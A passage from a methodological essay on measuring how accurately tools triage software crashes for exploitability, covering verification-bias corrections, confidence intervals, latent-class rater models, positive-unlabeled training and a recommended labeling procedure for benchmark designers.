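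Suppose an evaluator samples 100 of the 1,000 crashes and finds 30 exploitable, 6 of which have public exploits. Of the 94 sampled crashes without a public exploit, 24 (25.5%) are exploitable. Applying that rate to all 940 crashes without a public exploit gives 240, and adding the 60 that have one gives 300 exploitable crashes. By Doerfler and colleagues' formula, the 95% interval is 221 to 379, so between 16% and 27% of exploitable crashes have public exploits. This interval is much narrower than the one from two exploit collections, and it doesn't depend on how people choose which exploits to publish.

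*A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) lists the conditions for this kind of sample. Almost everyone chosen must take part, and the test must identify cases and non-cases without error, though the paper says this can be relaxed. The first condition means that investigators can't skip crashes that are hard to reproduce. The second is harder to meet because investigators can fail to exploit an exploitable crash. If they found only 16 of the 24, the estimated total would drop to 220 and the corrected precision to 57%. Such investigations therefore tend to underestimate the tool's precision, provided that every exploit the investigators count is genuine.

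### Sampling the crashes a tool didn't flag

If experts have checked only the flagged crashes, they can also estimate recall by checking a random sample of the unflagged ones. In the earlier example, experts found 240 exploitable crashes among the 310 that the tool flagged and 6 among a random 69 of the 690 that it didn't. Those 69 are a tenth of the unflagged crashes, so the 6 represent about 60, and the tool's recall is about 240 / (240 + 60) = 80%.

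Medical researchers call this the Begg-Greenes correction. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the general formula, which for crashes becomes

recall = (a / u) / (a / u + b / v)

where a is the number of exploitable crashes that experts found among the flagged ones, u is the share of flagged crashes they checked, and b and v are the same figures for unflagged crashes. Here a = 240, u = 1, b = 6 and v = 0.1. The same scaling gives 63 / 0.1 = 630 harmless crashes correctly cleared out of 700, for a specificity of 90%. The uncorrected figures were 98% and 47%.

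The estimate of 60 missed crashes is based on only 6 cases. A common 95% confidence interval for a proportion, the Wilson interval, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 6/69, n = 69 and z = 1.96, it runs from 4.0% to 17.7%. The tool therefore missed somewhere between 28 and 122 exploitable crashes, and its recall is between 66% and 90%. Checking more of the unflagged crashes narrows the range slowly:

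| Unflagged crashes checked | Found exploitable | Estimated number missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 6 | 28 to 122 | 66% to 90% |
| 138 | 12 | 35 to 101 | 70% to 87% |
| 276 | 24 | 41 to 87 | 73% to 85% |

These intervals are slightly too wide, especially in the last row, because the formula leaves out the share of the 690 that the experts checked.

An evaluator can often estimate recall more precisely with the same number of checks by checking fewer flagged crashes and more unflagged ones. The experts in the example checked 379 crashes, all 310 flagged ones and 69 unflagged ones, and the margin of error for recall was about 12 percentage points. If they had checked random samples of 100 flagged and 279 unflagged crashes, that margin would have been about 5 points. Precision would no longer have been exact, but its margin would have been about 7 points.

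Very good tools are the hardest to evaluate this way because experts find so few misses. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* describes a cervical cancer study that found no false negatives, which gave a corrected recall of 100%. One false negative would have lowered it to 70%. Similarly, if experts found no exploitable crashes among the 69, about 4% of the unflagged crashes could still be exploitable. That would be roughly 30 missed crashes. If the tool had correctly flagged 240, its recall could be as low as 89%.

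The correction also assumes that, within the flagged and unflagged groups, whether a crash is checked doesn't depend on whether it is exploitable. Experts who choose which unflagged crashes to check will probably pick the ones that look most suspicious. If 20 of the 69 they picked were exploitable, the formula would estimate 200 missed crashes and a recall of 55%. More elaborate statistical methods still need this assumption. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, tested new methods that give more weight to cases from groups with less checking. On simulated patients, these gave results comparable to those of Begg-Greenes and other established methods, all of which assume that the decision to check depends only on the test result.

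Evaluators can use the same approach for tools that sometimes answer "unknown". *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* adapts the correction to a breast cancer test that can return "suspect" as well as positive or negative. For crashes, experts would check a random sample from each of the three groups. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the correction to several tests at once. To compare two triage tools, experts would sample crashes that both tools flagged, that only one flagged, and that neither flagged.

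### Inferring the truth from several raters

An evaluator may have several opinions on whether each crash is exploitable but no proof. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating both the correct answers and each rater's error rates, using only a table of who gave which answer to which case. For yes-or-no questions, the method needs at least three raters.

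The Dawid-Skene method usually starts by treating the majority vote on each crash as the truth. It uses those votes to estimate the prevalence and each rater's recall and specificity, then uses the estimates to calculate the probability that each crash is exploitable. It repeats these two steps until the numbers stop changing. Suppose the estimated prevalence is 30% and three raters each have a recall of 80% and a specificity of 90%. If two of them call a crash exploitable and one doesn't, the two possibilities have these weights:

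exploitable: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.0384

not exploitable: 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0063

The probability that the crash is exploitable is 0.0384 / (0.0384 + 0.0063), or 86%. This probability is more informative than a majority vote, and a rater with a poor record would have less influence on it.

In 1980, Siu Hui and Stephen Walter published a related method that needs only two raters but requires two groups of cases with different prevalence. Within each group, the raters' answers can combine in four ways, and the shares must add up to 100%, so each group provides three independent numbers. These six numbers are just enough to solve for six unknowns, which are the two prevalences and each rater's recall and specificity. The method assumes that each rater is equally accurate in both groups. Kernel crashes and image-library crashes may well differ in prevalence, but a kernel specialist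 will probably judge the kernel crashes more accurately, which would violate this assumption.

In their basic forms, both methods also assume that raters' mistakes are independent given a crash's true label. Suppose 300 of 1,000 crashes are exploitable, and three raters all miss the same 100 exploitable stray reads but judge every other crash correctly. Each rater's recall is 67%, but because the raters never disagree, Dawid-Skene estimates perfect accuracy for each of them and a prevalence of 20% instead of 30%. Hui-Walter would fail in the same way. It also uses all six numbers to estimate the unknowns, which leaves none to test its assumptions.

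A sanitizer rule, an expert and an exploitation attempt should share fewer mistakes than a panel of similar AI models, but all three might still miss the same difficult crashes. Verified exploits make the Hui-Walter model easier to test. If one of the two "raters" is an exploitation attempt that never produces a false positive, its specificity is known to be 100%. The model then has five unknowns to estimate from six independent numbers in the data, which leaves one number to check the assumptions.

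### Training on incomplete labels

Developers who train triage tools have the same problem with missing exploits. Positive-unlabeled learning treats a crash without an exploit as unknown instead of harmless. One simple approach trains a classifier to predict the chance that a crash has a public exploit, then divides that chance by c, the share of exploitable crashes that have one. If exploits are missing at random and c is 20%, a predicted 12% chance of a public exploit means a 60% chance that the crash is exploitable.

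Suciu and colleagues built a similar correction into training. A classifier learns by adjusting itself to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly its predictions fit the labels. Their corrected loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ [y log((1 − p̃)p) + (1 − y) log(1 − (1 − p̃)p)]

Here N is the number of vulnerabilities, y is 1 for an "exploited" label and 0 otherwise, and p is the classifier's predicted probability that a vulnerability has a functional exploit. The term p̃ is the assumed chance that an exploitable vulnerability has a negative label, so 1 − p̃ corresponds to label coverage. If p̃ is 0, the formula becomes the standard loss.

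The correction reduces the penalty when the classifier predicts a high probability of exploitation for a vulnerability labeled "not exploited". If it predicts 90%, the standard loss is −log(0.1), or 2.30. With p̃ at 57%, the corrected loss is −log(1 − 0.43 × 0.9), or 0.49. Training therefore pushes the classifier less strongly away from a prediction that may be right.

One value of p̃ for all negative labels suits class-dependent noise. Suciu and colleagues' own version handles feature-dependent noise by applying the correction only to negative labels with a particular trait, such as being a buffer error. They tested both versions in the experiment described earlier, where they hid every functional exploit for one bug type during training. This table gives precision at 80% recall, which was 83% with the original labels:

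| Exploits hidden during training | No correction | Same p̃ for all negatives | p̃ only for the affected type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer errors | 78% | 78% | 81% |
| SQL injection | 61% | 61% | 81% |
| Cross-site scripting | 58% | 58% | 75% |

For buffer errors, the targeted correction recovered three of the five lost percentage points. Suciu and colleagues estimated p̃ as the share exploited among only 51 later buffer errors, whose labels they assumed were correct. The correction worked even though their estimate was 57% and the true share in the training data was 44%. But they had to know which bug type had the bad labels, and a developer may not know that.

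This improves the classifier, but it doesn't repair the labels in a test set. The same is true of noise cleaning, in which a model flags training labels that are likely to be wrong. Croft and colleagues found that their version raised recall by up to 23.4% in predicting which Firefox files contained vulnerabilities. Using it to clean a test set would be risky because the test would then favor tools whose predictions match the cleaning model's.

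### A labeling procedure for test designers

Test designers can avoid much of this uncertainty by recording more than "exploitable" or "not exploitable". They should first specify the question, the attacker, the build and the mitigations. For old software this can take hours per crash, as it did for Mu's analysts. The resulting labels also apply to fewer situations, so a designer who wants results with mitigations both on and off has to do some of the work twice.

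Each label should come with the kind of evidence behind it. For the overflow in the image viewer, a record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Can someone who sends a malicious file run code when the victim opens it? |
| Build and mitigations | Version 2.1 release build, randomized addresses on |
| Label | Unknown |
| Evidence | One AI agent tried for two hours and failed |
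| Date | December 1, 2026 |

Filling in these fields probably takes a few minutes while the work is fresh, but reconstructing them later can take far longer. Croft and colleagues needed about 100 hours to work out which files in 22 Firefox releases had been vulnerable, even though Mozilla keeps thorough public records. Designers should also keep each dated version of the dataset, which takes almost no effort.

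A crash should get a third label, "unknown", when nobody has shown that it is exploitable or has good grounds for ruling that out. Mell and Spring already describe the exploitation status of vulnerabilities missing from a KEV list as unknown. Using this label leaves far fewer crashes with firm labels, which widens the margins of error. Filling the gaps with severity scores would bring back the errors that the third label was meant to avoid.

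Scores should be separate for each kind of evidence. Suppose the tool's 310 flags are spread across the 1,000 crashes as follows:

| Evidence | Crashes | Flagged by the tool | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified exploit | 60 | 48 | Recall of 80% on these crashes |
| Attacker can't reach the faulty code | 40 | 3 | Specificity of 92.5% on these crashes |
| Failed exploitation attempt | 200 | 30 | 15% flagged, with details of the attempt |
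| No investigation | 700 | 229 | 33% flagged, with no accuracy score |

This makes each score less precise and leaves no single number for a leaderboard. But a single number would hide how little is known, because the tool's overall precision could be anywhere from 15% to 99%, depending on the true labels in the last two groups. Checking random samples from those groups would narrow that range.

Finally, designers should budget for retesting the negative and unknown labels. Wang and colleagues estimate that an attempt by GPT-5.5 cost about $35 on average across the full benchmark and took 70 minutes. At that price, retrying 200 crashes would cost about $7,000, and people would also need time to check that each successful exploit uses the right bug. Newer models and longer attempts may cost more. Designers should choose the crashes to retest at random, or at least record each crash's chance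 of selection so that they can weight the results. If they retest only the crashes that one tool flagged, that tool's score can only go up, while a rival's correct flags on other mislabeled crashes still count as false alarms.
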